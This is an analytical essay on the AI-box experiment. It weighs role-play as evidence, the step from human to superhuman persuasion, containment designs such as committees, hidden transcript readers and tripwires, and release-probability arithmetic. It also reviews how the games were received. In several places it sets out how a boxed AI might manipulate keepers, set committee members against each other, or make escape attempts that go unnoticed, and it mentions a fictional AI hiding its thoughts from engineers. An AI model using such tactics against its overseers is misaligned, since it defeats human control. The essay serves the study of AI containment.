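Imagining oneself in another person's position barely improved forecasts, even for experts, but talking with someone who answered back did help. Green and Armstrong argued that nobody can work through several rounds of moves and replies in their head, whereas a group that acts them out doesn't have to. This supports one of Yudkowsky's main complaints, because a person who says they can't imagine releasing the AI is using roughly the method that did little better than chance, while someone who plays the game has at least been through the conversation.

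One worry was that Green's choice of conflicts had put the game theorists at a disadvantage. He added three new conflicts in 2005, and across all eight, role-players were right 62% of the time and game theorists 31%. Nine conflicts is still a small sample, however many groups act out each one, because every group works from the same description. The researchers also knew the outcomes when they chose the cases and wrote the descriptions, and Mixon's work shows that wording can greatly affect a result. Most of the evidence comes from these two researchers, who advocate the method.

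Their success may not carry over to a gatekeeper. The students had no prior vow to defend, and they chose among a few options that the real parties might plausibly have taken. They were also playing other people, who have the same kind of mind, so a student who feels insulted by a low offer is a reasonable guide to how a nurse would feel.

### A hidden human playing a machine

Designers of computer systems have long had people play the part of machines. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, named after the man behind the curtain in L. Frank Baum's story, a user talks to what seems to be a working program while a hidden person produces some or all of its replies. This lets designers see how people would use a system before building it.

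At IBM in the early 1980s, John Gould and colleagues tested whether people could write letters with a typewriter that took dictation. No computer could then do this reliably, so a hidden typist transcribed the speech. The researchers varied whether users had to pause between words and how many words the machine could recognise, and found that some limited versions were as good as handwriting. Around the same time, John Kelley, who popularised the Oz name, used the method to build a calendar program that accepted ordinary English. He first answered users' requests himself, then wrote software based on what they had typed and stepped in less and less. The finished program handled 86% to 97% of requests correctly, depending on how strictly he scored it.

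Gould's study was informative about letter-writers but not about how to build a speech recogniser. Kelley learned what a program would have to understand, but he couldn't know how well it worked until he had written and tested it. In both cases, real users responded to machine behaviour that the designers had assumed and written down beforehand.

In 1991, Norman Fraser and Nigel Gilbert listed three requirements for such a simulation. A human must be able to do what the future system will do, the designers must be able to specify how it will behave, and users must find the simulation convincing. A typist restricted to a list of 1,000 words can meet the first two requirements, but a person playing a superhuman AI can't do what the AI would do, and nobody can yet specify how it would behave.

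The AI-box game also fails the third condition, since the gatekeeper knows that a person is typing. This could make persuasion harder or easier than it would be for a real AI. A gatekeeper might pity a fictional prisoner less than one they believed was real, or might be less suspicious of a fellow player than of a real machine. Designers of Wizard of Oz studies hide the human operator because people talk differently to a computer than to a person, and there is no reason to assume that gatekeepers are an exception.

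### Conditions for an informative role-play

These studies suggest that a role-play can teach something about real behaviour under certain conditions. The actors should resemble the people they represent in whatever drives the choice, and the same reasons should matter to both. The actors should have to respond to someone, since describing a response is a poor substitute. Neither the script nor the organisers should supply the answer. Researchers should also measure a property of the actor, because the actor can only guess at one that belongs only to the character.

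The gatekeeper's side of the game is fairly realistic. The gatekeepers are real people playing themselves, they have to answer a live opponent, and many of them have said that they will refuse. If one of them is persuaded, text has changed a real person's mind. The game is therefore much better evidence about gatekeepers than a survey that asks people whether they would open the box.

The main weakness of the AI-box game as evidence is that a gatekeeper may act for different reasons than a real keeper would. Geller's detached role-players went along with the experimenter because it was easy and nobody would be hurt. In the AI-box game, refusing is usually easier, so detached players should tend to refuse. This fits gatekeepers' reports that stepping out of the story protected them. A detached player's refusal is therefore poor evidence that a real keeper would refuse. It is better evidence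 of persuasion when an absorbed player releases the AI, but that player still lacks a real keeper's fear and responsibility, which might have prevented the release.

The script is another weakness, because the AI party writes much of it during play. Mixon changed what people expected to happen by changing how safe the learner seemed, and an AI party can make release seem safe by announcing that the AI's makers were careful. Alexei's rule removed this advantage by giving the gatekeeper control of the facts. Running many games under each rule, with gatekeepers assigned at random, would show how much of the AI party's success depends on its ability to announce such facts.

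Almost everything of interest about the AI in these games is part of a character played by a human. The AI's skill is the player's, and its motives are assumed, because the game begins with an AI that wants to get out and a player whose job is to get it out. When pinkgothic's AI begged Tarwedge to tell it that this was its first run, the plea was pinkgothic's idea of what a confined mind might say, though Tarwedge's response to it is evidence about Tarwedge. No number of such games can show whether a real AI would plead, bargain, lie or ask for its freedom at all.

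## The argument from a human persuader to a superhuman one

Since the games can't show whether a real AI would try to leave its box, anyone who uses them to predict what a superhuman system would achieve has to assume that it would try. With that assumption, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human playing the AI sometimes persuades a gatekeeper who had resolved to refuse.
2. A superhuman system would persuade at least as well as that human.
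3. Real gatekeepers would resist no better than the gatekeepers in the game.
4. Release depends on a person the AI can talk to.
5. Therefore a box guarded by a person is unsafe.

The "sometimes" in premise 1 carries over to the conclusion. If the premises are true, some real gatekeepers would release the AI, but we can't infer from them how many would or which boxes they guard.

Premise 1 needs only one genuine release, and the best-documented candidate is Tarwedge's release of pinkgothic's AI. The other premises need support from outside the games, because no game had a superhuman player or a real box.

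### A modest reading and a strong one

On the modest reading, the game only refutes the claim that "no words could ever move me". One LessWrong commenter defended the game as a response to people who had claimed that no amount of social skill would get an AI out of a box. If human skill is occasionally enough, the commenter argued, nobody can dismiss the risk from an AI with more of it.

If a gatekeeper releases the AI, that disproves only that gatekeeper's claim that they couldn't be persuaded, though it is also evidence for others that feeling certain beforehand is no guarantee. The modest reading also doesn't count against someone who never made such a claim, such as James Rogers, who wanted constraints on an AI only as a stopgap.

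Another commenter objected by imagining an experiment in which a coin toss decides whether the AI gets out. Anyone could reject that design without having a view on whether boxes work. This is a fair objection to treating the game as a model of a real box, but a weaker one to the modest reading, that a release is a real case of one person's words changing another's decision.

The strong reading uses the game to predict what superhuman systems will do. A Spectator article about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a cautious version of this prediction. The article describes the 2002 games, then says that a new superintelligence would probably depend on people at first and might have to manipulate them as the AI party did. This prediction needs premises 2, 3 and 4 as well as premise 1.

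### Does persuasion keep rising with intelligence?

Premise 2 seems true by definition if "superhuman" means superhuman at persuasion, because a system that persuaded less well than Yudkowsky would not qualify. But people usually call a system superhuman for its general intelligence, and such a system could be far better than any physicist at physics without being much better than a good salesman at changing minds.

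*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to do something harmful to the child. The comparison helps people picture the gap, but intelligence is only one of the adult's advantages. Adults remember being children, they control the food and the front door, and children are used to obeying them. A boxed AI has none of these advantages. Being much more intelligent than someone also doesn't always make it possible to persuade them, and parents sometimes fail to talk a two-year-old into putting on shoes.

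A reader of Yudkowsky's essay about the experiment pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win if the gatekeeper were a rock sitting on the "don't let Eliezer out" button. How persuasive someone is therefore depends partly on the listener, and extra intelligence helps only if the speaker can use it to find something the listener responds to.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested human and AI persuaders on a program that chose among three policy proposals. The program changed its choice only when it learned facts that mattered to the values the researchers had given it. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. Yet o3 outperformed human persuaders when the listeners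 were people. Newer models may be better at asking questions, but o3's results show that a system can persuade people by means that would fail on a strictly rational listener.

A gatekeeper can try to be more like the rock by following a rule never to release the AI, whatever it says. The gatekeeper could still ask the AI about cancer or engineering. But the rule is useless to a project that plans to release the AI eventually.

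Persuasion is also limited by how much the persuader can say. The blog post *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. The post compares an AI that may say only 500 words to a superhuman chess program that has half its pieces and loses to a mediocre player.

For extremely short messages this must be right. A single character can't contain an argument, and a researcher could test every key on a keyboard on volunteers in an afternoon. Ten-word messages are harder to rule out by testing, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ of them, so Caplan has to rely on a general view of how words work. His view is plausible, because short messages mostly work by connecting with what the listener already wants and believes. "Your house is on fire, get out now" will move almost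 anyone who trusts the speaker, because they already want to live. In Caplan's example, ten words would have to overturn that desire. A gatekeeper's resolve is presumably easier to overturn than the will to live, though harder than a preference between two brands of car.

Yudkowsky proposed a version of the game that tests this limit. The gatekeeper tells friends about a plan to type "AI DESTROYED" the moment the game starts, which would end the game. The AI party can have one sentence ready to send first. Yudkowsky thought he had a decent chance of winning if the stakes were high enough to make him play again. The gatekeeper who had released him in his third game offered to bet against him. Another commenter thought that one sentence, about the length of four tweets, might be too short for superintelligence to make enough difference.

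But the sentence would only have to make the gatekeeper curious enough to read a second one, not persuade them to release the AI. A length limit protects the gatekeeper only while they enforce it, and the AI can use its first few words to argue for more.

There is some evidence that single messages can only be so persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports an experiment with 25,982 people in which the leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that training a model to persuade, or giving it better instructions, made more difference than increasing its size did. A gatekeeper also faces a whole conversation, in which the AI can see which arguments fail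 and try others.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* replies that events are already proving them wrong, and cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued people in debates. But people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't test the prediction about self-interest. The reply also mentions people who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and these cases are more relevant to that prediction.

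Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit on persuading people to act against their interests, that limit may not protect a gatekeeper. It helps only while the gatekeeper still thinks that releasing the AI is against their interests. Tarwedge's AI appealed to his compassion and never asked him to sacrifice himself.

*Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on LessWrong, treats what Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte achieved by persuasion as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve. It answers the objection that these men were lucky in their times by suggesting that an AI could also wait for a crisis, and could back many human proxies and drop the unsuccessful ones. One reader was less sure, because natural selection has shaped human minds much more for persuasion than for mathematics, which might make people harder to beat at persuasion. A boxed AI with one gatekeeper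 has no crowd to address and no proxies to choose from, so the careers of dictators are a poor guide to what it could do.

Most of this dispute is about levels of persuasion far above what premise 2 requires. *Levels of superpersuasion* considers it unlikely that an AI could do more than match history's most charismatic leaders while tailoring its message to each of a great many people. Even that is far more than pinkgothic needed to win. A limit on persuasion well above human ability would refute the belief that a superhuman AI could talk its way past anybody, but not the claim that it could do what a hobbyist has done.

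### What changes outside the game

Premise 3 compares a gatekeeper in the game with a real one. The game's rules favour the AI party in some ways and the gatekeeper in others, and these advantages change when the rules no longer apply.

| | In the game | In life | The change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | A person who has prepared | A system more capable than any person | The AI |
| Time | A few hours | Possibly months, as keepers return to work each day | The AI |
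| Rewards | Fictional only | Perhaps real cures or real money | The AI |
| Facts | The AI party supplies them | Keepers can check some of them elsewhere | The gatekeeper |
| Leaving | Not before the minimum time | At any moment, or by switching the AI off | The gatekeeper |
| Advice | No real friends and no committee | Colleagues who can read every message | The gatekeeper |
| Knowledge of the gatekeeper | Whatever the AI party has found out | Whatever the project lets the AI find out | Depends on the project |

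The gatekeeper's advantages depend on how well the project is run. A gatekeeper who works alone at night, is free to chat and never checks what the AI writes has almost none of them. *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that prisons usually hold people despite imperfect security, which suggests that organisations can do better than one volunteer in a chat room, at least against prisoners of human ability.

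A project could train its keepers, but it is unclear what the training would use. In *I think for a superintelligence it would be a piece of cake*, a thread of LessWrong comments, someone asks how anyone could learn which training works without exposing keepers to a superhuman persuader, if even one failure would be too many. One suggestion is a release button that secretly does nothing, so that trainees can fail safely. Another commenter suggests making the button switch the AI off, because an AI that noticed it was still confined could ask the persuaded keeper to free it some other way. An AI that suspected the button was fake might avoid mentioning it. Practice against people or weaker systems is safer, but it carries the same risk of overconfidence as studying old logs.

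Withholding information about the keeper may also help. One commenter reasoned that the AI can learn about a particular person only what their messages reveal, and that the project could plant false details among the true ones. Another expected a superintelligence to use whatever works on people in general, so that individual differences would matter very little. Tuxedage's experience suggests that a human persuader depends heavily on knowing the opponent, so secrecy should be useful against an AI of roughly human skill. Nobody knows whether it would still be useful against a much more skilled one.

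Keepers can control the pace as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat even champion debaters, but its lead over debaters given extra coaching vanished when it had to write at human speed and length. A box could impose similar limits, but they would still leave the system as persuasive as an excellent human debater, and according to premise 1 a human is sometimes good enough to persuade a keeper.

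### Separating the conversation from the key

Premise 4 is the easiest for engineers to make false, since the person who talks to the AI doesn't have to be the person who can release it. A LessWrong commenter proposed a second gatekeeper who only reads transcripts and whose existence the AI doesn't know about. Other readers would look for lies or signs that the first gatekeeper was thinking badly, and could call a break or replace that gatekeeper. The commenter also suggested having separate copies of the AI talk to different people and comparing the conversations.

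Another commenter thought that the copies could keep their stories consistent by working out what the others would say. A third replied that each copy would also have to guess what had already happened in conversations it couldn't see, which is much harder than persuading a single person.

These measures make the AI's task harder, but they still leave people for it to persuade. Someone who reads a transcript is still reading the AI's words, although the AI can't adjust them to that reader's reactions. The first gatekeeper can also argue for release on the AI's behalf, and colleagues may trust a person they have worked with for years more than they would trust the AI. Only a lock that nobody can open would remove the danger of persuasion altogether, but then the project could never release an AI that turned out to be safe.

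### Is a 1% chance a floor?

One LessWrong commenter argued that even if these precautions cut the chance of a release to 1%, the result would still be catastrophic, because a system is only as secure as its weakest point. On this view, if an AI has a 1% chance of talking its keeper into disabling every other precaution, those precautions can never make the system more than 99% secure.

Another commenter replied that a project can lower the total risk by making attempts rarer. A prisoner who would be executed for a failed escape might not try one with a 1% chance of success, and designers might build an AI that would also decline such a gamble. The first commenter answered that this only changes the problem, because whatever risk remains becomes the new minimum. Citing the story of a North Korean camp escapee, the commenter argued that prisoners do try when conditions are bad enough, and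 that a 1% chance is worth taking if every alternative is worse. The proposed solution was to make the other 99% of outcomes fairly good.

A simple inequality shows what each of them needs. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let F, S and C be the value to the AI of freedom, of staying in the box and of failing. An AI that weighs its options in this way tries when

pF + (1 − p)C > S.

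If the AI values freedom at 100, staying at 20 and failure at 0, it tries to get out only when its chance of success is above 20%. If its chance is 1%, it tries only if it values staying at less than 1, roughly as someone in a brutal prison camp might.

This deterrent works only if the keepers notice failed attempts. A prisoner halfway over a wall is obviously escaping, but an AI that remarks on its confinement to win sympathy may seem to be just answering a question. If nobody notices, a failed attempt leaves the AI no worse off, so C equals S. The inequality then reduces to p(F − S) > 0, so the AI gains by trying whenever it would rather be free, however small its chance of success.

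The 1% is therefore a lower bound on the chance of release only if the AI tries to persuade the keeper and persuading the keeper is enough to get it out. If one boxed AI in ten would try, the overall chance of release is 0.1%. The chance is also 0.1% if every AI tries but a separate lock, which the keeper cannot open, stops nine out of ten of those that persuade the keeper.

A small remaining risk doesn't by itself justify going without a box. One commenter asked why a project shouldn't first prove that its AI is friendly and then take precautions anyway. Another agreed but worried that people who knew about the precautions would take the proof less seriously. That could cancel the benefit. If a box stops nine out of ten dangerous AIs, but relying on it makes people ten times as likely to build a dangerous AI, the box makes nobody safer.

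### A hundred attempts

An AI that talks to people every day may have many opportunities to persuade someone to release it, so a small chance of success on each attempt can become a large chance overall. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one release in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The result assumes that the attempts are independent, so 99 failures don't change the chance of success on the hundredth. Other assumptions that also start from a 1% chance give very different overall chances of success.

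| Assumption about 100 conversations | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Each is an attempt with an independent 1% chance | 63% |
| The same, but the AI tries in only 10 of them | 10% |
| One keeper has all of them, and 99% of people never give in | At most 1% |
| The chance halves after each failure because keepers learn | 2% |
| The chance rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure because the AI learns | Over 99% |

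If 1% of people are persuadable and the rest never give in, a project that replaces a single keeper with a new one picked at random for every conversation brings the risk back up to 63%. Rotating staff prevents the AI from getting to know anyone well, but it also gives the AI more chances to meet someone it can persuade.

The games can't tell us which row is closest to the truth, since both sides could learn from earlier ones.

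### Three gatekeepers

How much a committee of gatekeepers would help depends on how independent their decisions are. Suppose each of three gatekeepers gives in 30% of the time, and the AI gets out only if all three agree to release it. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all three give in is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they always give in or hold out together, the probability is 30%, and the second and third gatekeepers add no protection.

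The requirement that all three agree matters as much as independence. If each gatekeeper can open the box alone, the chance that at least one of three independent gatekeepers does so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, more than double the 30% risk with one. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which each committee member can free the AI alone but is allowed to only if the others agree. The AI can talk to each member secretly, and members can tell the truth or lie about those conversations.

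LessWrong readers disagreed about how much a committee would help. One thought that a group of mutually suspicious people would be much harder to convince than one person. Another thought it would help little, like raising a five-inch fence by half an inch. A third expected the AI to play the members off against each other by threatening to punish everyone except the one who frees it and convincing each that a colleague is about to give in. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a more ordinary example, in which an AI presents a leader with evidence that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The leader could be persuaded of this without believing anything as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3.

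The members are unlikely to be fully independent, even if they never speak to each other, because they would probably have similar training and see the same test results. Good keepers should also agree when the evidence is strong, so an AI that can fake strong evidence of its safety might fool all of them at once.

Even a little dependence between gatekeepers makes it much more likely that all of them give in. Suppose that in 10% of cases the AI finds an argument that works on all three. In the other 90%, each gives in independently with probability 22%, which keeps the overall rate for each gatekeeper at 30%. The chance that all three give in is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³, or about 11%, four times the figure for independent gatekeepers. Adding seven more gatekeepers would only reduce this chance to 10%, because the argument that works on everyone would work on them too.

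## How the games were received as evidence

McFadzean, the next gatekeeper after Russell, was the first person to judge one of Yudkowsky's results. As Yudkowsky retells it, McFadzean remembered that Russell had let the AI out but said that this "doesn't constitute a proof", and he was still convinced that nothing could persuade him. He then played and let the AI out himself. He was right that Russell's game wasn't proof, but that gave him no reason to be so sure that he couldn't be persuaded.

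### Mailing lists and forums

Two days after McFadzean announced that he had let the AI out, Michael Wiik told the list that the protocol was "ridiculous" and asked what it could prove if the AI party was free to lie. Yudkowsky replied that people kept saying they couldn't imagine being persuaded against their will, and that the experiment was meant "to show that they are wrong". That could mean they were wrong about how easily they could be persuaded, or wrong that an AI could be kept in a box. The two releases are much better evidence for the first.

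By 2008 the story had spread well beyond the list. Yudkowsky quoted comments that someone had forwarded to him from Something Awful, a humour forum. One reader called him "the scariest person the internet has ever introduced me to". Another was reminded of the Second Foundation, the secret psychologists in Isaac Asimov's novels. A third said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. A fourth thought that either the tests were fake or Yudkowsky had mind-control powers.

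Both the awed and the suspicious readers assumed that refusing was trivially easy, with $10 to gain and no real AI at the other end, so only extraordinary talent or fraud could explain a release. They did not consider more ordinary explanations, such as a gatekeeper who was curious or had become absorbed in the story.

Yudkowsky thought such people were "tempted to deny the data". He was using the games mainly as a lesson in attempting things that look impossible, and said escaping the box had never looked impossible to him.

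The same essay disclosed Yudkowsky's two losses, which made at least one reader more sceptical. This reader had known only about the wins, and had decided halfway through the essay to bet $2,000 against Yudkowsky's $100 that Yudkowsky could not persuade him. He would break even at those odds if Yudkowsky had a 1 in 21 chance of winning, so he presumably thought the chance was below 5%. Yet he thought a real transhuman AI could very probably persuade him. Another would-be gatekeeper expected such an AI to play him "like a fiddle", but was sure that no human could, including Yudkowsky.

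Yudkowsky's original policy excluded both men because they already accepted his conclusion about superhuman AI. They still doubted his demonstration, and nobody could attribute their doubts to a belief that a box would contain such an AI.

Some people treated the games as evidence about Yudkowsky himself. A list of jokes called "Yudkowsky Facts" includes one in which he escapes an AI box in a straitjacket at the bottom of a shark tank. One of his readers reasonably objected that if Yudkowsky could make people do things just by talking to them, he would never have had to worry about finding donors for his institute.

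On LessWrong, one commenter warned against using the secret wins to show that Yudkowsky was not a crank, because anyone who already suspected he was one would think it likelier that he had lied about winning than that he had won. The commenter wrote that a more recent win by somebody else helped, but they still wanted something they could "literally cite". An anonymous doubter's LessWrong post, *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), had a cooler reception and ended with a score of minus one. The first reply quoted Yudkowsky's assurance that he had used no trick and no bribe, and told the doubter to read the rules. That assurance came from the person whose result was in question, so it could do little to persuade someone who didn't already trust him.

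### The academic literature

The philosopher David Chalmers mentioned the games in a footnote to a 2010 paper on the singularity, the prospect of machines that design ever more intelligent machines. He considered keeping such systems in a simulated world with no leaks, and concluded that preventing all leaks was impossible or at least pointless, because even observing the simulation lets information out. He argued that a system far beyond human intelligence that could talk to us and wanted to leave would therefore succeed. It could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save, or work out from human psychology which messages would get it released.

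The footnote refers readers to "some experiments" in which humans play the AI and try to talk their way out. Chalmers doesn't mention who won, so his conclusion would stand even if Yudkowsky had lost every game. He still thought early systems should be confined to virtual worlds, with as little information about us as possible, because this would probably give people some time to study them safely.

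*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a paper about controlling an AI that only answers questions, cites Yudkowsky's web page and lists him among thirteen people thanked for their help. Anders Sandberg had discussed the game with him on the mailing list ten years earlier. The citation shows that specialists considered the games worth knowing about, but it is not an independent check on the results.

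The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave the games far more weight. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), he reports a general consensus among researchers that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine confined. He cites Vinge and Chalmers, then names Yudkowsky as the researcher who "did the most to discredit the idea" of a box, and writes that Yudkowsky "demonstrated that even human level intelligence is sufficient to escape from an AI-Box".

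Yampolskiy reports the score as three wins out of five, which Yudkowsky's own page does not give. But if human-level intelligence were sufficient, Yudkowsky should have won all five. At most, the games could show that it is sometimes enough against a single gatekeeper. Yampolskiy also describes Yudkowsky as challenging the gatekeepers, although for the last three games they approached him and offered money. He also leaves out the secrecy, so a reader would not know that the evidence for "demonstrated" is short messages from the players.

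Five years later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) put it more mildly in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, writing that the experiment "found that human factors make containing an AI difficult". This is closer to what the games can support, though "found" still suggests a study with data that others could inspect. The paper cites the page that lists only the two wins.

Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is no long-term solution, but want to use it while testing an AI until its makers can trust its goals. For the most dangerous systems, they propose channels too narrow to carry a message complex enough to manipulate someone. They also propose identifying information that an AI could use to manipulate people and withholding it from the AI. They borrow the idea of tripwires, which shut a system down if it behaves dangerously, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*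 (2014), and suggest using a container to stop the AI from disabling them. So the scholar who had credited Yudkowsky with discrediting the box was by then helping to design better ones. The two positions are compatible, because one gatekeeper releasing the AI after an unrestricted conversation is a reason to restrict the conversation and remove the gatekeeper's power to release the AI.

The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety research, is more cautious than Yampolskiy was in 2012. It describes the experiment as a game for exploring the pitfalls of boxing and reports that people playing the AI have won often but not always.

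### What the critics objected to

RationalWiki's *AI-box experiment* gives the harshest published verdict on the games. It takes Yudkowsky's losses to outsiders as evidence of how his ideas strike people who don't already believe them. It also says that keeping the conversations secret is contrary to scientific method.

RationalWiki's most general objection is that the game presupposes that people can be persuaded at all. The site documents many dogmas that people keep despite overwhelming argument and social pressure. This is a fair warning against assuming that a cleverer speaker always wins. But somebody talked many of these people into their dogmas, often with bad arguments. Their stubbornness shows that sound arguments often fail, which would do little to reassure a keeper, because the AI could use bad arguments too.

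The entry concedes that, because the rules favour the gatekeeper so heavily, consistent wins by the AI player would strongly support Yudkowsky's claim. Three wins in five games do not meet that standard, but the standard is too strict for a claim that something can happen at all.

Other critics thought a lone gatekeeper was a weak version of a box. In the thread that Byzantine Laser started on the Eclipse Phase forum, the poster Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because prisons have rules, checks on decisions and sanctions for disloyal guards. Another poster added that therapists talk to prisoners all the time without having the keys to their cells.

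A third poster answered that parole boards do free unreformed criminals who make a convincing case, though he was relying on media portrayals. An AI that its makers never intend to release is like a prisoner facing ordinary guards, but if they plan to release it once it has convinced them, it is more like a prisoner before a parole board.

A LessWrong reader made a related complaint in a comment on *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*. The reader said they would often tell a real AI that its proposal sounded plausible, then think about it overnight and perhaps ask other smart people. The rules of the game make both precautions nearly useless.

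The most persistent demand was for the logs. A poster on the Eclipse Phase forum who identified himself as a scientist doubted that the games had happened, since one person with two accounts could have played both sides. He also found the secrecy odd, because if he were worried about dangerous AI and had discovered how it might talk its way out, he would want everyone to know.

Arenamontanus replied that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, but he admitted that the doubter would then have to judge Arenamontanus's own credibility. He had already called the games a good reason not to be overconfident about controlling smart systems. But he thought somebody should run the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and publish a paper, because until then academics could cite it only as an anecdote. He suspected that nobody would bother, because many people working on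 AI ethics were already convinced and thought other problems deserved their time. In his experience, though, a surprising number of AI researchers still didn't realise that smart systems could be hard to control.

Another poster suggested that a gatekeeper should beat Yudkowsky, publish the log and forfeit the winnings. He added that Yudkowsky would now never agree to play him. No log of Yudkowsky's games has appeared.

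Later players received similar requests, and most were unsuccessful. A reader who asked the losing AI party in the frustrating game for a transcript, or at least a summary by the gatekeeper, was told that the gatekeeper had found the game uninteresting and wouldn't write one. Under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a reader pointed out that the two players could change the secrecy rule, which the protocol allows. But datawitch cited the rule as the reason for not explaining how Ra had won, and defended it by arguing that Yudkowsky would otherwise have had to defeat every challenger in turn.

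### What the players concluded

The gatekeeper who released the AI in Yudkowsky's third game still saw value in boxing. This gatekeeper later wrote that boxing and other limits on an AI's capabilities would work best on systems only modestly smarter than people, but seemed to take little effort and might help with stronger systems too. The gatekeeper thought the game provided "a bit of evidence" but did not show that boxing was useless.

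The gatekeeper added that nearly everyone they had discussed it with agreed, at Yudkowsky's institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worked. People at both institutes took the danger of superhuman AI very seriously and could easily have heard about the games. If the report is accurate, Yampolskiy's consensus against confinement did not include them, at least for boxing as one precaution among several.

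Tuxedage did change their mind after losing a first game as the AI, and became convinced that winning was "ridiculously easy", much easier than most people assumed. Tuxedage recognised that this claim needed a win to support it and soon beat SoundLogic, but an overall record of two wins in five games as the AI is hard to reconcile with it. A player who loses narrowly knows better than onlookers how close the gatekeeper seemed to come to letting the AI out, but may also overestimate how close it was.

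datawitch had been certain before playing Ra that a real superintelligence could break out, and was still certain afterwards. That belief didn't rest on experiments, datawitch explained, and a win over Ra would have been little evidence of being able to resist the real thing. datawitch still considered a human's win "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligence could do it, given how much harder the rules make the human's task.

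Weak evidence hardly moves someone who is already nearly sure. Suppose a release in a game is twice as likely if a real superintelligence could talk its way out than if it couldn't. Seeing a release would move someone who starts at 99% to 99.5%, and someone who starts at 50% to 67%. The games should therefore matter most to undecided people. After Tarwedge lost, his estimate of the chance that a real AI would get past him rose by far more than this ratio would justify.

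### The games in recent argument

When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, a journalist used the 2002 games to introduce their case in the Spectator article *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*. The article calls the games a thought experiment, although people really played them. It says the gatekeepers had been warned that the AI was dangerous to humanity, and that the AI had "only two hours" to win its freedom. But Yudkowsky's conditions included no such warning, and two hours was the minimum. Both changes make the releases look more impressive than they were, and the article doesn't mention the later losses.

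The article then moves directly from the games to chatbots, arguing that current systems can already manipulate people, and gives the example of an elderly man who left home to meet a chatbot. Nobody in that example had resolved to keep an AI confined, so it is much more relevant to whether machines can influence people than to whether a determined keeper would give in.

As The Spectator summarises it, the book's argument barely depends on an AI persuading a gatekeeper to release it. Besides manipulating people, a superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere or email a laboratory with instructions and payment for making a plague. In the book's story, a system called Sable hides its thoughts from its engineers and recruits human followers only after it escapes. Soares and Yudkowsky want an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist whom the article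 quotes against them, thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, but he doesn't dispute that one could talk its way out of a box.

The view Yudkowsky was arguing against in 2002, that an AI should be sealed in until it proves itself, has also become less common among the companies that sell AI. datawitch remarked that in real life "we don't even try to use AI boxes", since OpenAI and Google gave their systems internet access within months of launching them. This is a strong argument against expecting a box to protect the public by default. It doesn't settle whether a box could work, because developers can still isolate a system while they test it, which is the use Babcock and colleagues had in mind. The companies' decision to connect their systems also isn't an example of an AI persuading its keepers. They had never resolved to keep the systems offline, and they had a commercial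 reason to connect them, because customers find a system more useful when it can look things up.

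## Con artists, social engineering and cult recruitment as evidence about gatekeepers

People whose job includes refusing requests face real persuaders every working day. Office workers get emails from thieves who want their passwords, and prison staff spend years among people who want to get out. Security specialists use the term social engineering for getting past safeguards by deceiving the people who operate them. Researchers and auditors have tested it on thousands of employees, and unlike the AI-box games, these tests include a count of everyone approached.

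### Test emails

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or handing over a password. Many employers send their own staff harmless imitations and record who falls for them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 of these emails, which a large research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.5% of them. When a test also asked for login details, 3.0% supplied them. A click may be idle curiosity, so the 3% is the better guide to how often people give away something they are supposed to protect.

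How often people click on phishing emails depends heavily on the message. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, through eight monthly phishing tests in 2023. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

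A small group of careless people can't account for that 56%. Each employee received seven or eight messages on average, and the overall click rate was about 12.7%. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 64% would have done so at least once, which isn't far above the real figure. In the university tests, though, employees who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others, and Hydari's team attributes most of this gap to lasting differences between employees. An organisation could therefore pick somewhat safer gatekeepers by looking at their records, but someone who has refused several times may still give in to a different approach.

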